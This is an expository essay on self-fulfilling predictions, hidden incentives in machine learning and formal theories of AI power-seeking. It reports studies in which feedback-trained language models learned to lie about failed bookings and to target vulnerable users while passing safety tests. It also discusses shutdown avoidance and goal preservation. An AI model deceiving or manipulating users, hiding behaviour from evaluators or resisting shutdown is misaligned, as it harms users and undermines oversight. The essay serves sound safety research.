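People outside medicine may also take a forecast's success as proof that they were right to rely on it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that someone finds credible enough to use and that comes true because of how its use affects the outcome. Unlike Merton, they do not require the prediction to start out false.

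King and Mertens trace most such prophecies to a "process mistake", which means treating something as independent of one's own activity when that activity affects it. In their example, three police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software bug makes the predictions effectively random.

- One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas. The officers record more crime there, so the predictions seem to be right.
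- Another changes which officers patrol the predicted areas but not how many. Recorded crime doesn't match the predictions, and she has a reason to look for a fault.
- The third keeps her officers away from those areas to spare them stress. They record little crime there, and she too can see that something is wrong.

All three captains have the same worthless predictions, but only the captain whose own decisions made them come true has no warning that they are worthless. A prediction can also affect the measurement of an outcome without affecting the outcome. The extra patrols may increase only the amount of crime that officers notice, not the amount that occurs.

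King and Mertens describe self-fulfilling prophecies as producing errors without error signals. This description fits yes-or-no predictions, such as that a place will have high crime or that a patient will die. It is too strong for predicted probabilities, because the cancer model's calibration gets worse when the centre starts using it, and that is an error signal. But a centre that checked only the AUC would miss this signal, and refitting the model would remove it.

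A record of apparent success can then make the problem worse. The captain who sent extra patrols may trust the system more and rely on it more, even if its predictions stay the same. If the data scientists also add her crime figures to the system's data, later predictions will be based partly on where she sent her officers. King and Mertens call the first effect a credibility feedback loop and the second an outcome feedback loop. The newspaper's repeated refitting is also an outcome feedback loop.

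A prediction can also prevent people from learning without changing the outcome. Suppose doctors test a patient in a coma, expect a poor outcome, and withdraw life support, and the patient dies. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction affected only how the death came about. King and Mertens call this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy, as opposed to a transformative one, which changes the outcome. A measure of steering capacity that recorded only whether the patient died would be zero in the operative case. But the doctors can't tell which case they are in, and they can't learn anything about the quality of the test from the death. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore argues that doctors should be concerned about both kinds.

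It is also hard to say who should be held responsible for the outcome. The people who made the prediction can say they were only trying to describe what would happen, and the people who acted on it can say they were only preparing for what they were told to expect. King and Mertens think companies make this worse when they separate the analysts who build a model from the managers who use it, because neither group sees the whole process.

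### What developers and hospitals can do

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that predictions that shape the world create new responsibilities for developers, the organisations that use their systems, regulators and policy-makers. They say researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to this problem, and they call on those researchers to investigate and manage it.

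For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and the others cannot. Comparing the average outcomes of the two groups' patients shows whether using the model helps. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticise American and European medical regulators for issuing guidance that concentrates on models' accuracy after deployment, a focus that would not have protected the patients with fast-growing tumours.

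Developers can also change what the model predicts. It could predict survival with and without radiotherapy, instead of survival under whatever treatment patients used to receive. The cancer centre would then have seen that radiotherapy raised survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours and made no difference for slow-growing ones. Such predictions require data from large randomised trials, or records that include every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

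If a model keeps learning after deployment, its developers can give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for systems that predict whether further treatment would be pointless, but acknowledges that it would leave them with less training data. The most useful records would be from patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a prediction that it would fail.

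## How can a reason to steer arise in a system built only to predict, and how would it show?

A predictor gains a reason to steer when its outputs, or versions of the predictor itself, are selected based on outcomes that the outputs have influenced. Developers can introduce this selection unintentionally, for example by keeping whichever model scores best after release or by training on users' ratings. The causal influence diagram then has a path from a decision, through people's reactions, to a utility node. A trained system may also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, in which case a diagram of the official objective has the wrong utility node.

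### Keeping the forecasters who score best

Suppose a newspaper chain operates in four towns, each with its own bank and its own forecaster. As in the earlier example, publishing a forecast p makes the probability of a run 0.15 + 0.8p. None of the forecasters is trying to influence anything. The first always reports 0 and the second always reports 0.15. The third refitted its forecasts to past outcomes until they settled at 0.75, and the fourth rounds every serious risk up to 1. Their expected squared errors after publication are 0.15, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.05, respectively. Each month, the chain replaces its worst forecaster with a copy of its best one. If the scores match these expectations, all four forecasters will report after three months that a run is certain.

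A diagram of one forecaster's work may have no path from the run to anything the forecaster is trying to achieve. But the chain's choice of forecaster affects the forecast, the forecast affects the run, and the run affects the score the chain uses to choose forecasters.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in machine learning in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call a change in the data that an algorithm causes through its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a program could score perfectly by memorising the answers to its final test, but researchers hide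 this incentive by withholding the test.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" mainly warns that a routine change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. It tests population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Developers use it to find good settings, but because it also copies what the learners have learned, it selects for their behaviour too.

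Krueger and colleagues built two small tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no variance at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but reduces the next one. In the other test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. The learner's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect.

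Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests by ignoring the later benefit. With population-based training they often failed, especially in large populations and with short intervals between replacements. The selection step compares learners after their earlier moves have had an effect. A habitual cooperator earns 0 per round and a habitual defector earns −½, so selection copies the cooperators.

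A learner can also fail without any selection step, by acting on a future benefit that has no path to its objective. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it too was set to value only the current reward. It usually repeated its last move, so it cooperated mostly in rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperation look better than it was. This happened only under special starting conditions, and without them it always learned to defect.

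The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user made that type of user more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw were more likely to return. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders that were equally accurate, so greater accuracy alone does not explain the difference. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. They built the influence on users into it, so it can show that selection increases this influence but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

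Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from what it did. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the ordinary level, although with ten learners and replacement after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the recommender's users. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to that setting because the copies diverge, so the best recommendations differ between them.

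Context swapping would not help the newspaper chain either. It works by separating a learner from the later effects of its actions, but a forecast of 1 improves the forecaster's score on the same day. Even if the chain rotated its forecasters between towns every morning, the one who reported 1 would still score best.

### The firm as the decision-maker

A firm's managers can play the same role as the selection step in population-based training. Suppose a firm has two recommenders that predict old clicks equally well, but one tends to show calm posts and the other angry posts. The firm tests each on half its users for two months. With the invented numbers used earlier, calm posts get 5 clicks per visit from users who stay moderate, and angry posts get 8 from users they have polarised. The firm earns money from clicks, so it keeps the recommender that favours angry posts.

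If the recommenders learned only from old clicks, neither has an incentive to influence opinion, but the firm does. It decides which recommender to keep, its utility is revenue, and a path runs from that decision to revenue through posts, opinions and clicks. As in the earlier calculation, 4 of the 8 clicks come from the effect on opinion, so the firm has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even if nobody there knows why revenue rose. Comparing models on live users is a form of ex-post optimisation, which the firm carries out here even though the models do not.

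Where to put the decision node depends partly on what adapts. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on even if the heater started cooling the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a trained policy with fixed parameters is usually not an agent, but the process that trained it is. By this reasoning, an analyst who looks only at a finished recommender leaves out the part of the system that responds to revenue.

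As in the earlier Q-learning example, the incentives in the diagram depend on which part of a program the analyst treats as the agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a program with a critic, which estimates rewards, and an actor, which acts on those estimates. The diagram shows incentives on the next state and the reward if the whole program counts as one agent, but not if only the critic does. Their procedure identifies two agents, so the criterion for a single decision does not apply.

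The more a firm selects, the further it can steer in this way. A single choice between two recommenders can only favour effects that one of them already has, but a firm that runs hundreds of comparisons, each starting from the last winner, could build up an effect that none of its early models had. Consistent with this, learners failed Krueger and colleagues' tests more often when populations were larger and replacement was more frequent.

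### Training on users' approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies. This further training adds a path to the diagram from the reply, through its effect on the person, to the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its own users rate its replies.

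They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models and received a thumbs up or thumbs down. An algorithm called KTO then adjusted the model towards replies the users liked and away from those they disliked. The researchers repeated this until approval stopped rising.

| Setting | What simulated users approved of | What the model learned to do |
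|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire they had expressed | Encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The pleasant experience they had after taking it | Leave out the harms, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

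These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although they often went against the model's safety training. But only two settings clearly gave the model a reason to change something about the user. The ticket buyer's rating depended on what they believed about the booking, and the advice seeker's rating depended on what they did afterwards. In the therapy and political settings, users already had the desire or opinion and rewarded the model for agreeing with it. If agreement strengthened the desire, that could be a side effect. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated user always enjoyed the harmful action.

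In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In effect, the model was responding to how easily each user could be swayed, which is the kind of response incentive that deserves suspicion. This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find, because a tester who talks to the model as an ordinary user will probably get good advice.

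The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model had flagged as harmful worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the model reason privately before it replied, they found some signs of deliberate strategy, but mostly justifications for whatever training had rewarded. A developer who searched this reasoning for a plan to manipulate might therefore not find one.

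Other language models played the users, so the experiment does not show how often real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and the result with 2% of users supports this. They also expect the problem to arise under other training methods, since its cause is the flawed ratings. A second method gave similar results in preliminary experiments.

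### A goal that the objective does not contain

Incentive analysis starts from the objective that designers assign, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes an example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later moved it, the program ignored it and ran to the end. A diagram of the training objective would include a path to utility through collecting the coin, but the program behaved as if its utility depended on reaching the end of the level. The two goals had always led to the same behaviour in training. A program trained with coins in many places learned to collect them.

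The same ambiguity could exist in a predictor. Suppose a forecaster learns from old bank records, which its forecasts could not affect. Its aim might be to report the probability that the records support, or to make its report and the outcome agree by any available means. During training, it can adjust only its report, so either aim leads to the same forecasts and the same score. The two aims would lead to different behavior only after the forecasts are published, when a forecaster with the second aim could improve the match by changing the outcome.

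CoinRun shows that a program trained to act can learn the wrong goal. It is not evidence that predictors learn goals of this second kind, because training on the bank records never rewards a forecaster for affecting anything. But the absence of a path in the training diagram does not prove that a forecaster has no such goal. Carey defines his incentives by what an optimal agent would do, and his thesis contains no experiments on AI systems. Finding out what a particular system has learned requires examining that system.

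### Guaranteeing the outcome

One way to test whether a system acts to bring about an outcome is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system's behavior changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* bases its definition of intention on this idea. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not have started the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he still would have if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

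Formally, an agent with policy π intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y fixed at the values it takes under π].

The alternative becomes at least as good once Y is guaranteed. The analyst may guarantee Y in only some settings of the exogenous variables. No smaller set of variables or settings can be enough, because the test must exclude side effects.

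The test works well on the forecaster who is scored on the outcome that follows publication. This forecaster reports 1, which makes the probability of a run 0.95 and the expected loss 0.05. Reporting 0.95 would raise the expected loss to 0.0835, because a run would be less likely. Now suppose that the bank will fail on exactly the mornings when it would have failed after a forecast of 1, whatever the newspaper prints. Reporting 0.95 would then have an expected loss of 0.0475, so the forecaster would switch to it. The forecaster was therefore exaggerating in order to cause runs. The refitted forecaster, by contrast, would still report 0.75 if the probability of a run were fixed at 0.75.

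The guarantee must not reveal what will happen on a particular morning, because an honest forecaster who learned that the bank was certain to fail would also change the forecast. A tester therefore has to break the link between the forecast and the run while keeping the run as likely as before.

The test can also miss steering. If the recommender's user were certain to become polarised anyway, angry posts would still get 8 clicks and calm posts only 3, so the recommender would still show angry posts. By this definition it does not intend to polarise the user, although by Carey's test it does. Angry posts both polarise the user and get more clicks once the user is polarised, so the recommender has a reason to show them even when polarisation is guaranteed.

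A second version of the definition uses observed behaviour instead of comparing utilities, so the tester doesn't need to know the system's goal. The two versions are equivalent if the system behaves optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Ward, the paper's first author, and his co-authors tested the behavioural version on the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said the word unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple". When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

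Another of the paper's examples is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. It is at least as likely that the added sentence made the model recognise the subject or give more weight to avoiding harm. A prompt that guarantees an outcome can also change other influences on a language model's response. Checking every smaller set of outcomes is also infeasible in practice, as acknowledged in the paper.

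### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues change the effects of a system's actions instead of guaranteeing an outcome. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, the mouse will start going left once it has had time to learn this. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

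Two further checks show what the mouse is after:

- To find out whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, make the cheese independent of its position. If it then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
- To find out whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice will achieve, remove every effect of the choice. If it then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been adapting for the sake of those effects.

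The procedure recovers the correct diagram under further assumptions, including that agents behave optimally after every change. The experimenter does not need to know in advance which variables are decisions or utilities, but must be able to change how each variable works. The system must also be able to learn about the changes. A predictor with fixed parameters may not respond at all, so the experimenter would have to retrain it in each changed environment.

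The bank forecasters respond differently to the two kinds of intervention. The third column below gives the report when the probability of a run is fixed at the level the usual published report produces. The last column gives the report after depositors' susceptibility has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 and the forecaster has had time to adapt.

| How the forecaster is scored | Usual report | Probability of a run fixed | Depositors less susceptible |
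|---|---|---|---|
| On the published outcome | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Refitted to the last round | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only when the report is withheld | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

(In the last row, the probability is fixed only on days when the newspaper publishes the report.) As before, the refitted forecaster has no incentive to influence its readers, but its report still changes with their susceptibility. An experimenter who changed only susceptibility could mistake this for an attempt to steer, and would need the other intervention to tell the two forecasters apart.

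Kenton and colleagues differ in how they interpret a similar case, the redesigned recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how posts affect opinions will change the predictions, and therefore which posts the recommender chooses. Kenton and colleagues say that this can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. This interpretation calls for caution, because the refitted forecaster adapts to its readers in the same way but does not steer them, even though steering would get it a much better score. Their practical conclusion does not depend on this interpretation. They conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if the rules governing the other variables, including the reward, do not depend on how people react.

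### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Both interventions give a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation begins with a proposed utility function. For every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level. This gives a range of predictions, from a system that pursues the goal perfectly to one that acts at random. MEG is the score of whichever prediction fits best:

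MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n))],

where π is the system's actual policy, π′ is one of the predicted policies, the sum is over decisions D, and n is the number of options for each decision.

For example, suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8 and has an average log score of −0.50. Guessing at random scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have the maximum MEG, 0.69. A system that cannot influence its supposed goal has a MEG of zero.

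When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. This would suit an investigator who suspects that a recommender is trying to change users' preferences but does not know in which direction. They also prove that if a decision affects a later variable only through an earlier one, and has no other connection to the later variable, the system's MEG is at least as high for the earlier variable. In the bank's diagram, a forecast affects the run only through withdrawals. If the forecaster's MEG for the run is high, its MEG for withdrawals will be high too, so the investigator need not wait to see whether the bank fails.

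The researchers measured MEG in a simulated agent that had to cross a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. MEG dropped towards zero as they made the agent act more randomly. It also dropped when they enlarged the goal area, because more policies do well when a goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it. These environments were tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be impractical for large ones.

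MEG gives the same score to a system that achieves the worst possible result as to one that achieves the best. Suppose the bank forecasters can report only 0, 0.15, 0.75 or 1, and the proposed goal is accuracy after publication. The forecaster that reports 1 gets the maximum MEG, 1.39, because that is the best of the four reports. The forecaster scored only when its report is withheld reports 0.15, which happens to be the worst, so it also gets 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues mention an alternative that makes the measure negative for systems that do worse than random. With that version, the second forecaster gets −1.39 and the refitted forecaster about −0.25.

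MEG also depends heavily on which variables the investigator measures. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so a language model's MEG for the text it writes would be of very little use. An investigator who measured only withdrawals from one bank would miss a forecaster that was influencing withdrawals from another. The investigator must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, because records of past behaviour are not enough. A MEG value calculated in one environment may not hold in another. For example, the CoinRun program would look highly directed towards the coin in any level where the coin was at the right-hand end.

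## How does a powerful predictor differ from a system that seeks power?

A powerful predictor can change outcomes, while a power-seeking system chooses actions because they preserve or increase what it will be able to do later. If an alarming forecast in a newspaper could lead 200 depositors to withdraw their money, the newspaper has power whether or not it prints that forecast. Printing it uses that power, but the newspaper seeks more power only if it chooses today's forecast in order to have more influence next month.

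A newspaper printing its last edition can still use its power, but it has no future influence to seek. A newspaper can also gain power without seeking it, if its honest forecasts attract readers. If it uses its power to raise a false alarm, it may lose power because readers stop trusting it.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It uses Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between a finite number of states. The next state depends on the current one and the system's action, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R gives each state a number. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The optimal value V\*_R(s, γ) is the largest expected total discounted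 reward the system can get starting from state s.

Optimal value measures how well the system could pursue one goal from s. To measure how well it could pursue goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the system has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

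Suppose a system can stay on or shut down. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in one of three states, A, B or C. If it shuts down, it remains in state D forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

After shutting down, the system gets D's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. After staying on, it can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so its POWER is 3/4. If the system maximizes its long-run average reward, it will stay on unless D has the highest of the four rewards, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

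### What "most reward functions" means

The main theorem doesn't depend on that choice of distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. D gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, which makes staying on optimal. Turner and colleagues call a claim true for "most" reward functions if, for any set of rewards, it holds in at least half of the possible assignments.

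The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. There must be a way to swap pairs of states that turns every long-run outcome available after the action with fewer outcomes into one available after the other action. Here, swapping D with A is enough. For every reward function that makes shutting down best, exchanging the rewards of D and A produces one that makes staying on best. Staying on is also best under additional reward functions because it leaves B and C available. The outcomes available after the two actions must also share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be optimal.

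Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the system can never leave. Most reward functions then favour avoiding it, because the system could usually end up in many other states. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available, so most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score. A version of the theorem covers every discount rate, but it requires a copy of whole routes through the environment, including their end points, and few environments are that regular.

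An action can lead to more POWER without being the best choice for most goals. In another example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. But the action that leads to less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, because passing through the higher-POWER state is usually a detour.

Turner and colleagues say that an action seeks more POWER than an alternative if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition doesn't depend on the system's reasons for acting. A system that stays on because it likes state A seeks POWER in this sense, even if it doesn't consider B and C.

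### POWER and performative power

Performative power and POWER both take a maximum and an average, but in a different order. Performative power averages over people for each action and then takes the maximum over actions, so it describes a single action applied to everybody. POWER takes the maximum over policies for each goal and then averages over goals, so the policy can differ between goals.

| | Performative power | POWER |
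|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How far people change | How much reward the system could get |
| What it maximises over | Actions in a given set | Policies, separately for each goal |
| What it averages over | People | Possible goals |
| Whether goals enter | No | Yes, as a distribution of possible goals |
| Whether time enters | One action at one moment | All later steps, discounted by γ |
| What it describes | A position | A position |

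Like empowerment, POWER can be insensitive to the size of an effect. Suppose every outcome has an independent random reward, as before. The newspaper then has a POWER of 2/3 whether it chooses between forecasts that lead permanently to 20 and 21 withdrawals or between forecasts that lead permanently to 20 and 220. An investigator could avoid this by using a distribution in which similar outcomes have similar rewards.

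On the day of its final edition, the newspaper still has a performative power of 0.20, because performative power measures only what one action could do now. Once that edition is out, the newspaper has no more choices to make, and its POWER is 1/2, the same as that of the system that shut down.

POWER is also calculated as if the system knew how to get what it wants. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would lead their reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, although it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore offer a second version, which replaces the optimal policy with the one the system would use for each goal. Suppose the newspaper's five forecasts lead to five different permanent outcomes. If the newspaper doesn't know which forecast leads to which outcome and chooses at random, its POWER under the second version is 1/2. Once it has learned how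 depositors react, its POWER is 5/6. Its performative power is the same before and after it learns this, because the depositors haven't changed.

The theorem describes how agents tend to act across reward functions. Neither quantity describes such a tendency. For a forecaster with one known objective, an analyst can work out directly whether more influence would help.

### An incentive to have more readers

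In a causal influence diagram, power-seeking appears as an instrumental control incentive on a variable that represents the system's future reach. For the newspaper, that variable is readership. The diagram admits this incentive because arrows run from today's forecast to later readership, from readership to later bank runs, and from those runs to later scores.

Suppose, as before, that a forecast p makes the probability of a run 0.15 + sp, but the depositors' susceptibility s now grows with readership. Today s is 0.6. Printing a forecast of 1 attracts new readers, who stay and raise s to 0.8 from the next round on. Any other forecast leaves readership unchanged. The newspaper scores the forecaster by squared error on the outcomes that follow publication and adds up the losses over ten rounds. These numbers are also invented.

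| Strategy | Loss in first round | Loss in each later round | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Always print 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

With the original readers, a forecast of 1 in the first round scores 0.10 worse than a forecast of 0, but the extra readers improve the score by 0.10 in every later round. The forecaster therefore does best to print 1 immediately if there are at least three rounds.

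The test for the incentive keeps the first forecast at 1 but gives the newspaper the readership it would have had after a forecast of 0. The forecaster would then print 0 in later rounds, and its total loss would be 1.60 instead of 0.70, so the incentive is present. The forecaster also prints 1 in the first round to gain the extra readers, because without them that strategy would do worse than always printing 0. If the extra readers would arrive whatever it printed, it would print 0 in the first round and have a total loss of 0.60.

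The same forecaster would have no such incentive under several other arrangements:

- The newspaper scores each round separately, and the forecaster cares only about the current score. Later readership then has no path to that score, and the forecaster prints 0.
- The forecaster refits its forecast to the last round's outcomes, which future readers can't affect.
- The newspaper scores only the forecasts it withholds, which nobody reads. (If the forecaster adds up its scores over many rounds, it may still have an incentive to influence something else, such as the bank's health on later days.)
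- Subscribers are tied to long contracts. Readership then affects later scores, but the forecast does not affect readership.

A ten-round problem contains ten decisions, but the simplest criterion covers only one. Everitt and colleagues suggest treating the whole policy as a single decision that sets the rule for every round. An analyst can then establish that the policy has an incentive to influence readership, but not which forecast the incentive applies to. Everitt and colleagues also suggest fixing the rules for the other decisions, as in the test above, but caution that real policies may adapt.

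An incentive on readership can be an incentive to have fewer readers. If nobody read the newspaper, s would be 0, and an honest forecast of 0.15 would have an expected loss of 0.1275. With its original readers, whose reactions make the outcome harder to predict, the forecaster can only achieve a loss of 0.15. A larger readership is better than none only if it raises s above about 0.72. A forecaster that could not reach that level would prefer to lose its readers, which would improve its score and reduce its performative power to zero. The diagram has the same path whether a predictor would seek power or give it up, so an analyst needs the numbers to tell which it would do.

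This complicates any general claim that systems seek power. More readers change what each of the newspaper's forecasts does, rather than simply adding to its options. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the claim may have limited value for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

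### From most goals to real systems

The claim Tarsney examines is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these means are useful for a wide range of final goals. The power-seeking theorems formalize part of the thesis.

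Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and often can't observe everything that matters. The theorems also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

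Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs much more than the theorems provide. He separates three claims:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation states may seek power without destroying every rival because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

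Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems to support the third claim. One is that the theorems concern a later step in the argument. If a system already had a goal that required disempowering people, a tendency to avoid shutdown would make it harder to stop. But that tendency doesn't show that the system would have such a goal, since POWER is just as useful to a system whose goal is to save whales.

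Thorstad also argues that designers could easily reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that the system can move around in but never leave. In the earlier example, if shutting down gave access to five idle states instead of one, the highest of eight different rewards would fall in Dreamland in 5/8 of the arrangements, so most reward functions would favour shutting down. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible system would value all the idle states about equally, so adding more would make little difference. But Thorstad points out that this reply means abandoning the method of counting arrangements that produced the original result. The theorem remains true, but the example shows that the share of arrangements favouring an outcome can't be read as its probability without some further reason to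 think that each arrangement is equally likely.

Thorstad's last objection is that a system acts on the goals it has, regardless of what it would do if those goals were rearranged. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to those outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of arrangements that would lead him to do harm, without making him any more likely to do it. He thinks a capable system with reasonable training is in a similar position.

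An earlier paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), offers a partial reply by considering only the goals that are consistent with a system's training. If a goal favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state where the system could stay and keep collecting rewards produces a goal that favours staying on. When neither state appeared in training, the swap doesn't change the rewards the system received there, so both goals fit the training data equally well. Counting only these goals brings the argument closer to the goals a trained system might really have, but it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each of them, which is the point Thorstad disputes.

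### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, it has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable action, and the chances for the other two are 33% and 29%.

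Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, as in the example of the three end states. If an agent chose at random among four complete plans, three of which began with staying on, it would have a three-in-four chance of staying on. But he denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the plans begin with playing, so an agent that chose a plan at random and kept to it would probably play.

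The third bias is towards keeping current desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If all three outcomes have independent random values, it would keep its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

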